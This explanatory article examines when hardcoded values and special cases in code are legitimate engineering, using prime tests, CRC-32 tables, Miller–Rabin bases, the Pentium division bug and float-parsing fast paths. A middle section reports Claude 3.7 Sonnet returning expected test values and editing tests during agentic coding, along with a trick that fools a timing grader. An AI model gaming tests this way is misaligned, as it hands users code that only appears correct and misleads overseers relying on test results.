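# Hardcoded values and special cases in code: legitimate engineering or overfitting to tests

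## What hardcoding is and when it becomes a problem

Hardcoding means writing data or answers directly into a program's source code when the program could instead compute them or read them from outside while it runs. The term began as an analogy with hardwired circuits and still suggests something fixed, because a programmer usually has to edit the source and rebuild the program to change a hardcoded value. Most working software contains some hardcoded values, such as physical constants, version numbers and fixed text. These values rarely change, and there is little benefit in recomputing π each time a program starts.

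Complaints about hardcoding are much older than language models, and many of them concern assumptions that held on the author's own machine. Some Windows programs look for the user's files in a folder named My Documents, which is called Documenti on Italian versions of Windows. Some copy-protected programs looked for a particular file on a floppy disk and stopped working on computers without a floppy drive. In both cases the value was right wherever the author was likely to try it but wrong somewhere the program was supposed to work. A newer version of this failure occurs when a language model that was rewarded in training for passing tests writes the tests' expected answers into its code. Such code can look much like ordinary, useful stored data.

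### Tables, shortcuts and tests

A lookup table is a set of stored answers, indexed by input, that a program consults instead of computing them. Programmers use one when fetching a value from memory is faster than computing it. Memoization also stores answers, but it collects them while the program runs, so none need to appear in the source code. The first time a function receives an input, it does the full computation and stores the result. When it receives that input again, it returns the stored result. This is safe only if the result depends on nothing except the input.

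A fast path is a quicker route through the code for some inputs. The program takes it when a condition called the guard is true, and otherwise runs the general code, called the fallback. For example, network routers often handle common packets in hardware and unusual ones in slower software.

Whether a hardcoded value or special case is right or wrong depends on what the code is for. The specification is what the task and its documented context require the code to do. The input domain is the set of inputs for which the specification requires a correct answer, and tests sample that domain. Visible tests are those whose inputs or expected outputs the code's author can see. Someone else keeps the held-out tests, also called hidden tests, and runs them only after the author submits the code.

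### Four programs for one task

Suppose the task is to say whether a whole number n, with 0 ≤ n < 1,000,000, is prime. The visible tests are 2, 17 and 7919, which are prime, and 9 (3 × 3) and 91 (7 × 13), which are not.

The first program uses trial division. It tries every possible divisor up to the square root of n.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    d = 2
    while d * d <= n:
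        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 1
    return True
```

For 91, the loop stops at 7. For 7919, it tries the 87 numbers from 2 to 88, finds no divisor, and returns True.

The second program stores one bit for each of the million numbers in the domain, 125,000 bytes in total, and looks up the bit for its input instead of doing arithmetic on primes.

```python
TABLE = b"\xac\x28..."  # 125,000 bytes, one bit per number

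def is_prime(n):
    return bool(TABLE[n // 8] >> (n % 8) & 1)
```

The first byte, hexadecimal ac, is 10101100 in binary. Read from right to left, its bits show which numbers from 0 to 7 are prime, with ones at 2, 3, 5 and 7. In the same order, the bit for 7919 is the last one in byte 989, counting bytes from 0.

The third program stores the answers for n below 1,000, which takes 125 bytes, and falls back on trial division for everything else.

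```python
SMALL = b"\xac\x28..."  # 125 bytes, answers for n below 1,000

def is_prime(n):
    if n < 1000:
        return bool(SMALL[n // 8] >> (n % 8) & 1)
    return trial_division(n)  # the first program
```

Here the guard is `n < 1000`. Four of the visible tests go through the table and only 7919 reaches the fallback.

The fourth program has a line for each visible test.

```python
def is_prime(n):
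    if n == 2: return True
    if n == 9: return False
    if n == 17: return True
    if n == 91: return False
    if n == 7919: return True
    return False
```

All four programs pass the visible tests. Three of them contain stored answers, and the full table, which stores by far the most, is correct on the whole domain. Only the five-case program is wrong. It returns False for 3, 5, and every other prime the tests leave out, which makes 78,495 wrong answers in a million. This program uses test special-casing, which means it treats inputs differently because they appear in the tests, when nothing in the specification calls for it.

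The full table deserves some suspicion too. If one bit were wrong, say the bit for 561, the program would still pass all five tests. Its correctness depends on how somebody filled in the table, which the tests barely check.

### What passing the tests establishes

Write f for the function that the specification fixes on the domain D, P for the function that the program actually computes, and T for the finite set of test inputs, a subset of D. Then:

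- P passes the tests if P(x) = f(x) for every x in T.
- P is correct if P(x) = f(x) for every x in D.

A correct program passes if the tests' expected answers are right, but incorrect programs can pass too. In the prime task, there are 2^1,000,000 ways to assign yes or no to a million numbers. Five tests fix five of those answers, so 2^999,995 functions pass, and only one of them is f.

Computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone trained a model to write code. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, describes an earlier framework by John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, who wanted a theory of testing alongside the theory of proof. They studied rules for choosing test sets. A rule is reliable if the program either passes every test set the rule allows or fails every one. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one allowed test set fails.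 If a rule is both reliable and valid, passing any single test set it allows proves the program correct. The rule "use 2, 9, 17, 91 and 7919" is trivially reliable because it allows only one test set, but it is not valid for the five-case program, which passes that set despite its errors.

Testing a function on every possible input is both reliable and valid. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, because somebody can try them all. A modern computer can easily check a full table of a million inputs against a trusted prime-tester. Exhaustive testing is hopeless for a function that takes two 64-bit integers, because it has 2^128 possible inputs.

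In practice, testers have to assume something about the program beyond what the tests show. One such assumption, which Bougé credits to Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand, is that the domain divides into regions where the program is either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, so one test per region is enough. For the prime task, a tester might divide the domain into primes and all other numbers, and feel fairly safe after testing three primes and two other numbers. The five-case program violates the assumption because the only primes it handles correctly are the three in the tests.

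Another assumption is that the programmer is competent. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) observed that finding test data that proves a program correct is undecidable, except for trivial classes of programs. They settled for a weaker conclusion: if a program gives the right results on the test data, it is either correct or "pathological". A program is not pathological if it was written by a competent programmer who understood the task well, and such a program is either correct or close to correct. They called this the competent programmer hypothesis. It makes the tester's job manageable, because the test data only has to distinguish the program from versions that differ from it by a small mistake.

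The five visible tests are reasonably good at catching small mistakes. If the trial-division program used `d * d < n` instead of `d * d <= n`, it would call 9 prime, and the test at 9 would catch the error. But a version that starts from the divisor 3 would pass all five and still call 4, 8 and 10 prime. A sixth test at n = 4 would expose that mistake, but the five-case program would also pass this test, because it classifies nearly every number as not prime.

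The five-case program is pathological in Budd and colleagues' sense, because no small correction would turn it into a prime-tester. Their hypothesis concerns the programmer's competence and understanding, and assumes the programmer was trying to compute f. It does not cover a programmer who knows what a prime is but aims to pass the tests.

### Training on test results

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using a program, called the verifier, that checks each answer and sets the reward. For coding tasks, the verifier is typically a test suite. In the simplest arrangement, a solution earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model to make solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. If the verifier for the prime task ran only the five visible tests, all four programs would earn the same reward. The five-case program would then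 be an example of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

In 2025, Anthropic documented this behaviour in its commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's system card, a report on its testing and safety, included a section headed "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". According to the card, the model occasionally resorted to special-casing in agentic coding environments, where it edits files and runs tests by itself. Most often this meant "directly returning expected test values rather than implementing general solutions", though the model also sometimes changed the tests to match its output. It typically did this late in a session, after several general solutions had failed, and often labelled the special case in a comment. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing had missed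 it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which followed in May 2025, had a chapter on the behaviour. It defined hard-coding as "writing solutions that directly output expected values" and special-casing as "writing insufficiently general solutions", in both cases to pass tests. Programmers already used both terms, but the cards applied them to a fault in trained models, which Anthropic reported was less frequent in the newer pair.

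In one example in the second card, a function that computes integrals has four tests, one of them deliberately broken. The broken test expects 0.152621 for an integral whose true value is about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote a correct numerical method. When the fourth test kept failing, it added branches that compare the formula with each of the four test formulas and return a stored number, even for the three tests that were not broken. In the code as printed, these branches override the working method and ignore the limits of integration, so a user who asked for the integral of x² from 0 to 2 would get 0.3333, the tested answer for 0 to 1, instead of 8/3.

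Claude Opus 4, given the same task and the same minimal instructions, also added a special case, but a narrower one. It rescales the result only when both the formula and the limits match the broken test, and the model included a note to the user that the expected value looked wrong. When instructed to write a general solution and report any incorrect tests, it left the method unchanged and reported the error. The formal statement excludes this case because the test disagrees with f, so no correct program can pass it.

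Another transcript shows that a hardcoded value can be hard to notice. Claude Opus 4 had to add size tracking to a query-parsing library, and it calculated most sizes by adding the lengths of an expression's parts. One test expected a size of 10, which the model could not derive. In the submitted code, a branch for that test's input sets the size to 10, between two branches that calculate the size. Someone reading the file without the transcript could mistake the 10 for a constant from the library's documentation.

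Anthropic's definitions identify the behaviour well enough in cases like these, but they are harder to apply to the prime programs. The full table directly outputs the expected value for every number in the domain, so only the phrase "to pass tests" can exclude it, and that phrase concerns why the answers are there. Whether the table is "insufficiently general" depends on the standard of generality, since it has no answer for 1,000,003 but the specification doesn't require one.

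Two criteria could separate acceptable hardcoding from the problematic kind. Under the first, generalization, stored answers and special cases are acceptable if the code also gives correct results on inputs it is meant to handle but its author never saw in a test. Under the second, provenance, a hardcoded value is acceptable if it comes from the specification, a derivation or a measurement, and unacceptable if somebody copied it from the tests.

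## Precomputed tables and constants

A lookup table uses memory to save time, which is worthwhile only if the program needs the answers often enough to justify the work of filling the table. A programmer can put the values into the source code before compilation, or the table can be filled during compilation or while the program runs.

CRC-32 is a 32-bit checksum that formats such as gzip store alongside data so that software can detect corruption. The usual code for it relies on a table of 256 numbers, which programs have stored in their source code, generated at compile time, or computed at run time. Apple publishes a copy of gzip's generator program, which prints the table as C source code for a programmer to include in a file. The Linux kernel has used a generator that runs whenever somebody compiles the kernel. The sample code in *GZIP file format specification version 4.3* (Deutsch,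 1996) fills the table the first time a program asks for a checksum. In Debian's *crc32.c*, part of the Zip compression program, a build option switches between storing the table and computing it at run time. Some languages directly support computing values at compile time, such as C++, where a programmer can mark a function `constexpr` so that the compiler can evaluate it and keep only the results.

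Deutsch's code fills all 256 entries at once. Memoization adds one entry for each new input, which suits functions with too many possible inputs to tabulate in advance. In Python it takes one extra line:

```python
from functools import cache

@cache
def fib(n):
    return n if n < 2 else fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

Without the `@cache` line, computing `fib(40)` takes 331,160,281 calls, because the function keeps recomputing the same small cases. With it, the function computes each of the 41 values from 0 to 40 once. This cache never discards anything, so its memory use grows with every new input. Every stored answer came from the function, so the table is exactly as correct as the function. A table in the source code has no such guarantee, because whatever produced it may no longer exist.

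### How the CRC-32 table works

CRC-32 treats the data as a long polynomial whose coefficients are bits, and takes the remainder after dividing by this one:

x^32 + x^26 + x^23 + x^22 + x^16 + x^12 + x^11 + x^10 + x^8 + x^7 + x^5 + x^4 + x^2 + x + 1

In this arithmetic, subtraction is the same as exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The code stores the polynomial as the hexadecimal constant edb88320, with the x^0 bit at the left end and the x^32 term omitted. Its first digit, e, is 1110 in binary because the polynomial has the terms 1, x and x^2 but no x^3. A copy of the UnZip program in the source repository of KolibriOS, a small operating system, contains a few disabled lines that rebuild this constant from the exponents. According to a comment beside them, they are there to explain how to recompute it.

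The following function computes the table entry at position n. It starts with n and repeats one step eight times: it shifts the value right by one bit and, if the bit shifted out was 1, XORs the result with the constant.

```python
def crc_entry(n):
    for _ in range(8):
        if n & 1:
            n = 0xEDB88320 ^ (n >> 1)
        else:
            n = n >> 1
    return n
```

For n = 1, the first step gives edb88320. The next five steps only shift, giving 76dc4190, 3b6e20c8, 1db71064, 0edb8832 and 076dc419. The last of these is odd, so the seventh step shifts it and XORs the result with the constant again, giving ee0e612c. The eighth gives 77073096, which is entry 1.

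To process a file without the table, a program keeps a 32-bit running value c. For each byte of the file, it XORs the byte into the lowest eight bits of c and performs the same eight steps. Those lowest eight bits alone determine which steps bring in the constant, while the other 24 bits just move down eight places. So there are only 256 possible cases, and the program can look up the combined effect of the eight steps:

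```python
c = TABLE[(c ^ byte) & 0xFF] ^ (c >> 8)
```

For a file containing only the letter a, which is byte 61 in hexadecimal, the running value starts at ffffffff and the position in the table is ff XOR 61, which is 9e, or 158 in decimal. Entry 158 is 17b7be43. XORing it with the shifted running value, 00ffffff, gives 174841bc, and flipping every bit gives the checksum, e8b7be43. A program that special-cased a test on this file would store that checksum, whereas the table stores values the code can use to compute the checksum of any file.

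Each entry takes four bytes, so the table takes 1,024 bytes, or 1 KiB. Nobody could reliably spot a wrong digit among 256 numbers of this kind by eye, and the test on the one-letter file uses only one entry. Checking them all takes one more line:

```python
assert TABLE == [crc_entry(n) for n in range(256)]
```

A bigger table is faster still, at least in benchmarks. In January 2025 the Linux kernel had four general-purpose versions of CRC-32: one worked bit by bit, and the others handled one, four or eight bytes at a time. The eight-byte version needed 8,192 bytes of tables. Biggers (2025), writing on the kernel's mailing list, noted that larger tables were faster in small benchmarks, up to about sixteen bytes at a time. But Biggers objected that these benchmarks, which call the function in a loop, don't measure the effect of a large table displacing other data from the processor's cache,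 its small, fast memory. Many processors also have dedicated instructions that make the general code unnecessary. Biggers therefore proposed keeping only the 1,024-byte table, and Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, merged the change.

### Storing some points and computing the rest

A table can also cover inputs it doesn't list. Suppose a program stores the sines of all 91 whole degrees from 0 to 90. For 30.5 degrees, it can average the entries for 30 and 31, which gives 0.507519. The true value is 0.507538. This method, called linear interpolation, is off by at most about 0.00004 anywhere in the range, because the sine curve bends only slightly within one degree. That bound comes from calculus, so it holds even for angles that nobody has tested.

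Mathematical libraries need around sixteen correct digits, so they replace the straight line with a more accurate correction. Revy (2018), in *Exact Lookup Tables for the Evaluation of Trigonometric and Hyperbolic Functions*, sets out the usual method for sine. The library first reduces the angle to a small range and splits it into a nearby table point h and a small remainder l. It looks up sin h and cos h, computes sin l and cos l with short polynomials, and combines them:

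sin(h + l) = sin h · cos l + cos h · sin l

For the exponential function, the corresponding identity is e^(h + l) = e^h · e^l. In both cases the library must round the stored values to fit the machine's number format, and that rounding error carries over into the result.

In the 1980s Shmuel Gal found a way to shrink this error without storing longer numbers. The table points don't have to be evenly spaced, so each h can be moved very slightly. This changes the digits of e^h beyond the end of the stored number more or less at random. Trying about 1,000 neighbouring values on each side should produce an h for which e^h lies within 1/2000 of a last-place bit of a number the machine can store. Each stored value is then as accurate as if it had about ten extra bits. After the correction, the result is accurate enough to determine which way to round about 99.8% of the time, and the library uses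 slower high-precision arithmetic for the rest.

Sine is harder because the same h has to work for both sin h and cos h, which cuts the chance of success from roughly one in a thousand to one in a million. In *Gal's Accurate Tables Method Revisited*, Stehlé and Zimmermann say the precomputation takes a lot of computing and give an algorithm that drastically reduces it. Without an explanation, the unevenly spaced points in one of these tables would have no obvious pattern, but anyone with a high-precision calculator can check that each stored value is as close to the true one as the method requires.

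### Constants that an exhaustive search justifies

Sometimes the hardcoded part is just a couple of small numbers, as in the Miller–Rabin primality test, and the only reason to trust them is that somebody has searched for counterexamples. To test an odd number n, let n − 1 = 2^s · d, with d odd, and choose a base a that is not divisible by n. If n is prime, then either a^d leaves remainder 1 on division by n, or at least one of a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), ..., a^(2^(s−1)·d) leaves remainder n − 1. If neither holds, n is composite.

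Some composite numbers also pass, and mathematicians call them strong pseudoprimes to that base. The smallest for base 2 is 2,047, which is 23 × 89. Here n − 1 is 2 × 1,023. Since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2,047, and 1,023 is a multiple of 11, 2^1,023 leaves remainder 1 too. As *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW primality test* (2020) notes, Michael Rabin proved that a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases. A program that picks 20 bases at random therefore has at most a one in 4^20 chance of accepting a given composite.

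Fixed bases need a different justification, namely the smallest composite that passes for all of them. According to OEIS's *A014233*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, that number is 1,373,653 for bases 2 and 3. Jiang and Deng (2012), in *Strong pseudoprimes to the first 9 prime bases*, point out that below such a bound the test is deterministic, meaning that it gives the right answer every time. This version is therefore exact for the prime task, whose inputs stop below 1,000,000:

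```python
def is_prime(n):  # exact for n < 1,373,653
    if n < 4:
        return n in (2, 3)
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return False
    d, s = n - 1, 0
    while d % 2 == 0:
        d, s = d // 2, s + 1
    for a in (2, 3):
        x = pow(a, d, n)
        if x in (1, n - 1):
            continue
        for _ in range(s - 1):
            x = x * x % n
            if x == n - 1:
                break
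        else:
            return False
    return True
```

If somebody copied this function into a program that handles larger numbers, it would report 1,373,653 as prime, although it equals 829 × 1,657. The bound in the comment is therefore as essential to the solution as the bases. With base 2 alone, the function would still pass all five visible tests for the prime task, but it would be wrong for 2,047, 3,277, 4,033 and other numbers in the domain.

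Programmers do lose track of such limits. *GNU GMP mpz_probab_prime_p pseudoprimes* lists composite numbers that pass the primality test in GMP, a widely used arithmetic library. According to GMP's documentation, a number that passes is only a "probable prime", but many applications treat the result as proof.

Anyone can confirm the bound for bases 2 and 3 by comparing the function with trial division on every smaller number. Larger bounds require more trust in published results. Sorenson and Webster (2015), in *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases*, found that the bound for the first twelve prime bases is a 24-digit number, too large to test every number below it. They built candidates from their prime factors and used theorems about which primes can occur together to discard nearly all the combinations. Even so, they needed a university's cluster supercomputer. Those twelve bases,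 2 through 37, are enough for 64-bit integers, but the first eleven are not, because the composite number 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 fits in 64 bits and passes for all eleven.

### The Pentium division bug

The CRC-32 table, Gal's tables and the Miller–Rabin bases each have a stated domain and a source other than the tests, and someone can regenerate the values or check every one. Intel's 1993 Pentium processor shows how a table can go wrong when its makers are mistaken about its domain.

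The Pentium divided numbers by a form of long division in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. At each step, the circuit looked up the next digit q from the current remainder p and the divisor d, and then computed a new remainder:

new p = 4(p − q · d)

Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, shows that the Pentium's division method works only while the remainder p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3, where d is the divisor. The circuit used seven bits of p and four bits of d to choose among 2,048 table entries. Many entries stood for remainders outside the allowed range, and Intel set them to 0. But five entries near the upper limit contained 0 when they should have contained 2. If a division reached one of them, the circuit subtracted nothing, the next remainder was about four times the limit, and later digits could not correct the error.

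About one in 400 entries in the Pentium's division table was bad (five of 2,048), but only about one random division in nine billion went wrong. Edelman proved that the circuit could reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the fifth to tenth binary digits after the point in the divisor were all ones. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) reports that the large routine test suite for Mathematica, a program for technical computing, never hit the bug naturally. The error rate depended heavily on the data, though. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (2005), Pratt subtracted a millionth from integers below 100 and divided the results by each other. About one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

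Intel found the fault through testing in May 1994, after the chip was on sale. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, found it independently while computing with prime numbers. He was also counting primes as a check, and according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, his count disagreed with the published figure on 13 June 1994. He searched his 3,000 lines of code and found a compiler bug before tracing the error to the processor. Replacing the faulty chips cost Intel $475 million.

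Pratt explains why a test suite designed to cover the whole table could miss the bad entries. If the designers believe an entry is unreachable, they won't write a test to reach it. Random testing doesn't depend on that belief, and Pratt estimates that it would have exposed an error about once every 75 minutes of continuous division.

Accounts differ on how the zeros got there. Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's explanation that a script for copying the table onto the chip left out a few entries, and mentions a rival claim that somebody had wrongly proved them unnecessary. For *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff read the table from the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of which could never affect a result. All 16 lay along a boundary that was 1/8 too low, so he blames a mathematical mistake in the program that generated the table. Pratt had suspected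 the same mistake. The pattern of missing entries makes this account more convincing than a copying error.

Comparing the chip with the generator's output would expose a copying error but not a wrong boundary in the generator, because both would contain the same mistake. A better check is to confirm that the digit in each entry keeps the next remainder within 8d/3. Edelman describes a checker by Randal Bryant that does this, and warns that the check depends on correctly identifying the unreachable entries. Intel's repair made that less important because, as Shirriff found, it set all the unused entries to 2 instead of correcting only the five bad ones. The simpler pattern also reduced the circuitry from 112 rows to 74.

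## Fast paths with a general fallback

A full table has to be right for every input in the domain. A fast path has to be right only for the inputs that satisfy its guard. Write g for the guard, F for the quick calculation and G for the fallback. The program returns F(x) when g(x) is true and G(x) when it is false. The fast path is correct if:

- F(x) = G(x) for every x in the domain D for which g(x) is true.

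When this condition holds, the program computes the same function with or without the fast path, so the whole program meets the specification if the fallback does. A guard that is too wide can produce wrong answers, but making it narrower than necessary only slows the program.

### Reading decimal numbers

Programs often convert text such as 0.1 into the binary numbers that processors use. The usual 64-bit format stores a number as m × 2^p, where m is a whole number of at most 53 bits. Most decimal numbers have no exact equivalent in this format, so the converter must return the nearest number that does. If two are equally near, it returns the one whose m is even. The decimal input can be written as w × 10^q, where w is its digits read as a whole number, so 3.14159 is 314159 × 10^−5.

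The quickest route, which William Clinger described in 1990, has the guard w ≤ 2^53 and −22 ≤ q ≤ 22:

```python
POWERS = [float(10**k) for k in range(23)]  # 1 to 10^22

def to_float(w, q):
    if w <= 2**53 and -22 <= q <= 22:       # guard
        if q >= 0:
            return float(w) * POWERS[q]     # fast result
        return float(w) / POWERS[-q]
    return general(w, q)                    # fallback
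```

For the input 1245e14, the code looks up 10^14 and multiplies it by 1245. *Number Parsing at a Gigabyte per Second* (Lemire, 2021) explains where the limits come from. The double-precision format can hold every whole number up to 2^53 exactly. It can also hold 10^22 exactly, because 10^22 is 5^22 × 2^22 and 5^22 is less than 2^53. The IEEE 754 standard requires processors to round a single multiplication or division correctly, so if both numbers are exact, the result is the closest double to the true value.

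Many ordinary numbers fail this guard. For example, 83.109421000000111, a map coordinate in a benchmark file, has a w more than nine times 2^53. The next route, the Eisel–Lemire method, accepts any w of up to 19 digits, which always fits in 64 bits. If q is below −342 the answer is zero, and if q is above 308 it is infinity (unless w is zero). For each q in between, a table holds the first 128 bits of 5^q, or of a reciprocal when q is negative. Powers of five are enough because multiplying by a power of two only changes p. The table takes about 10 KiB, and Lemire gives the short Python script that generates it.

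The mass of the electron in kilograms, 9.109e-31, takes this route because q is −34 when w is 9109:

1. Shift 9109 left by 50 places, so that it fills 64 bits.
2. Multiply it by the first 64 bits of the table entry for −34, which are 84ec3c97da624ab4 in hexadecimal. The top 64 bits of the product are 49e6a7201cf62ab0.
3. Drop the last nine of those bits, which leaves 10,400,639,386,286,870. This number has 54 bits, one more than m needs.
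4. The extra bit, at the right-hand end, is 0, so round down. This gives m = 5,200,319,693,143,435, and the answer is m × 2^−152.

The stored power is cut off after 64 bits, so the product can be slightly too small. This matters only if the nine dropped bits are all ones, because then a small addition could carry into the bits the method keeps. This happens for 2440254496e57, where the top of the product ends in a3ff. The method then also multiplies by the second 64 bits of the table entry, and the ending becomes a400. *Converting Binary Floating-Point Numbers to Shortest Decimal Strings* (2026) describes the method as about four times faster than its predecessor, which David Gay published in 1990.

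Lemire's original version had one more guard, for cases that two multiplications might not settle, but he never found an input that triggered it. Mushtak and Lemire (2022), in *Fast Number Parsing Without Fallback*, proved that no such input exists. They showed that, for each q, any w that triggered the guard would lead to a fraction unusually close to a ratio computed from the table entry. A standard procedure called continued fractions lists every candidate, so a script could check them all, and it found none that triggered the guard. Removing the guard cut the instructions per number from 271 to 257 on an Intel processor.

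Inputs with more than 19 digits can still need a slow exact method. For example, the numbers in the format nearest to 9007199254740993.00000000001 end in 992 and 994. Without the final 1, the input would be exactly halfway between them, and the tie would go to 992, whose m is even. The final 1 makes 994 correct. Lemire's library takes the first 19 digits as w and runs the Eisel–Lemire method on both w and w + 1. If the results match, that result is correct, because the true value lies between the two. Here they differ, so the library runs slower code that can take every digit into account, which means 768 digits in the worst case. Lemire found that the two results matched for about 99.8% of random 19-digit values.

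### Guards set while the program runs

The limits 2^53, 22 and 19 follow from the number format and the size of a machine word, so a programmer can fix them in advance. Other guards depend on what the program happens to be doing. Consider this loop in Python:

```python
def total(items):
    t = 0
    for x in items:
        t = t + x
    return t
```

Python's `+` works on whole numbers, fractions, text and lists, so the general instruction has to check the types of its operands before it can add them. *PEP 659* (Shannon, 2021), the design document for a faster version of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, proposed specializing instructions for the types or values they are currently handling. According to CPython's guide *Adding or extending a family of adaptive instructions*, each operation that can be specialized has an adaptive instruction that counts how often it runs and periodically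 tries to replace itself with a specialized form. Until it succeeds, it does the work of the general instruction.

After a loop has added a few integers, CPython can switch to an instruction that only adds integers. A guard checks the types of both operands before each addition. If one is a float, such as 2.5, the guard fails and CPython runs the general addition, so the total is still right. If the guard keeps failing, CPython can specialize the instruction again for other types.

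JavaScript engines use a similar technique, called an inline cache, to read an object's properties. When a program first reads `point.x`, the engine finds x by a general search and records the object's layout and the position of x within it. The next time, it checks whether the object has the same layout. If so, it reads that position directly. Otherwise, it searches again.

These special cases come from inputs the program has already received, much as the fourth prime program's special cases come from its tests. But CPython's fast instruction still does the addition, and the general instruction handles everything else, while the fourth prime program does no calculation for any input.

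### How fast paths break

Suppose a programmer adds 10^23 to the table of powers in `to_float` and raises the upper limit on q to 23. 10^23 lies halfway between two adjacent numbers that the format can represent, and the table stores the lower one. The results for 1e23 and 2e23 are still right, but 3e23 comes out one unit too low in the last place. In Python, `2 * 1e23 == 2e23` is true and `3 * 1e23 == 3e23` is false. Gay's converter extends the fast path safely by rewriting 3 × 10^23, for example, as 30 × 10^22, so that both factors are exact.

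Mistakes like this are common even in carefully reviewed software. In *PALLAS*, Huang, Allen-Bond and Zhang (2017) studied 172 bugs in 65 fast paths in the Linux kernel. One fast path in the memory manager needed 19 fixes after developers had tested, reviewed and accepted it. Thirty of the bugs were in the conditions for choosing a path, 36 were in the output, and 41 were in supporting data such as caches. About 40% of the bugs gave incorrect results, which can go unnoticed for longer than a crash.

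In a kernel, F(x) = G(x) has to cover everything the code changes in memory as well as the value it returns. Linux's two routes for allocating memory share a variable that controls how the allocator behaves. Huang and colleagues describe a bug in which the code accidentally modified this variable and caused later allocations to go wrong. A test that checked only the first allocation could miss it.

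The two routes can also agree at first and later produce different results, when somebody changes the general code or its data and forgets to update the fast path. Huang and colleagues built a tool to find such faults and ran it on 90 fast paths in Linux, Android, the Chromium browser and a networking program. They confirmed 155 bugs, which had been in the code for 3.1 years on average. In 12 of them the fast and slow routes returned different values, and in eight the code updated some data but not the cached copy.

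A fast path can hide faults in the general code too, because it keeps that code from running. CPython's string-to-float converter, based on Gay's code, has a shortcut called bigcomp for long inputs. In *Additional potential string -> float conversion issues* (2010), Dickinson describes a stress test that turned the shortcut off by raising a limit from 40 digits to 4,000. One input of several hundred digits then crashed the general code, and another came out wrong in the last bit. Dickinson had found no input that caused the crash with the shortcut on. The shortcut was no more reliable, accounting for about nine of the 11 or 12 bugs he had recently found in that file.

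A direct way to find such faults is to run both routes on the same random inputs:

```python
for _ in range(100_000):
    w = random.randrange(2**53 + 1)
    q = random.randint(-22, 22)
    assert fast(w, q) == general(w, q)
```

`fast` is the code behind the guard, and `general` is the fallback. If the programmer who raised the limit to 23 also raised it in this loop, the two would return different results for more than a third of the inputs with q = 23, and the loop would stop almost at once.

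This kind of comparison can miss rare errors. Exploring Binary's *Correctly Rounded Conversions in GCC and GLIBC* compared a widely used C library with Gay's converter on random decimal strings and found no errors. A reader then tried 2^−1075, which is exactly halfway between zero and the smallest positive number in the format. The C library returned the smallest positive number when it should have returned zero, as Exploring Binary's *GLIBC strtod() Incorrectly Converts 2^-1075* (2013) reports. A random string is very unlikely to land exactly on a halfway point, so it is better to choose many of the inputs close to such points. Exploring Binary's *A Bug in the Bigcomp Function of David Gay’s strtod()* describes a reader who did this and found a 53-digit number that Gay's shortcut converted one unit too high.

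### Removing the fast path

The correctness condition suggests a way to check a special case whose purpose is unclear. A programmer can remove it, or make its guard always false, and rerun the program on the tests and on as many other inputs as practical. If the special case is a legitimate fast path, only the program's speed will change.

Without its table, the third prime program uses trial division for every number. All five tests still pass, and the answers are the same for all million numbers. Without its five special cases, the fourth program has only `return False` left, and the tests at 2, 17 and 7919 fail. The tests at 9 and 91 still pass, because False happens to be right for them. Removing only the lines for 9 and 91 would change nothing, so all the special cases should be removed together.

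The check doesn't work on the second program, the full table, because removing the table leaves nothing to run.

If disabling a special case changes the result, the program depends on it, but the reviewer still has to find out why. When Dickinson switched off the shortcut in CPython, a mistake in the general code caused a crash. In the integral example from Anthropic's system card, removing the branches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet added would make the fourth test fail, but only because that test expects a wrong answer.

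The check also has a gap, because a special case copied from the tests can sit in front of a perfectly good fallback:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7919:
        return True
    return trial_division(n)
```

This program passes the check because removing the branch changes no answers. It even meets the correctness condition, with `n == 7919` as the guard. If the task is only to give correct answers, the branch is pointless but harmless.

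The branch becomes a problem if the task is to make the function fast and the grader times it on the five visible tests. Trial division takes by far the longest on 7919, so skipping that work makes the program look much faster, although it is no faster for any other number. Compilers have exploited benchmarks in a similar way. The branch may be the entire deception, yet it would still pass the removal check as a legitimate fast path, because removing it changes only the speed.

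Timing the program with and without the branch on new inputs would expose the trick, but the measured gain from even a legitimate fast path depends on which inputs are chosen. In Lemire's benchmarks, Clinger's fast path handled all the whole numbers, 8.8% of the map coordinates and none of the random fractions between 0 and 1. The third prime program's table covers four of the five visible tests but only one in a thousand numbers in the domain. It could be a useful optimization for people who mostly check small numbers, but a benchmark that sampled the whole domain evenly would show almost no gain.

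## Compatibility fixes for named programs and devices

Operating systems and web browsers contain code that checks which program, website or device it is dealing with, and behaves differently for the ones on a list. These special cases are meant to change the result, whereas a legitimate fast path changes only a program's speed.

Raymond Chen, who worked on Windows 95 compatibility at Microsoft, describes an early example in *Handling Compatibility Hacks*. A program written for Windows 3.1 opened the printer settings by finding the Control Panel window and searching its File menu for a Printer item. The Windows 95 Control Panel had no such item, so the program sent it a meaningless command. Microsoft's developers made Windows 95 create a decoy Control Panel window for the program to find. When the program sent its command to the decoy, the Printers folder opened.

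### How Windows recognizes and fixes a program

According to *Tales of Application Compatibility*, a chapter of Chen's book, Microsoft could at first fix such problems only by changing Windows for every program. Windows 95 had flags that changed its behaviour for particular programs, and developers could reuse a flag when another program had the same fault. In rare cases, they patched the faulty program itself.

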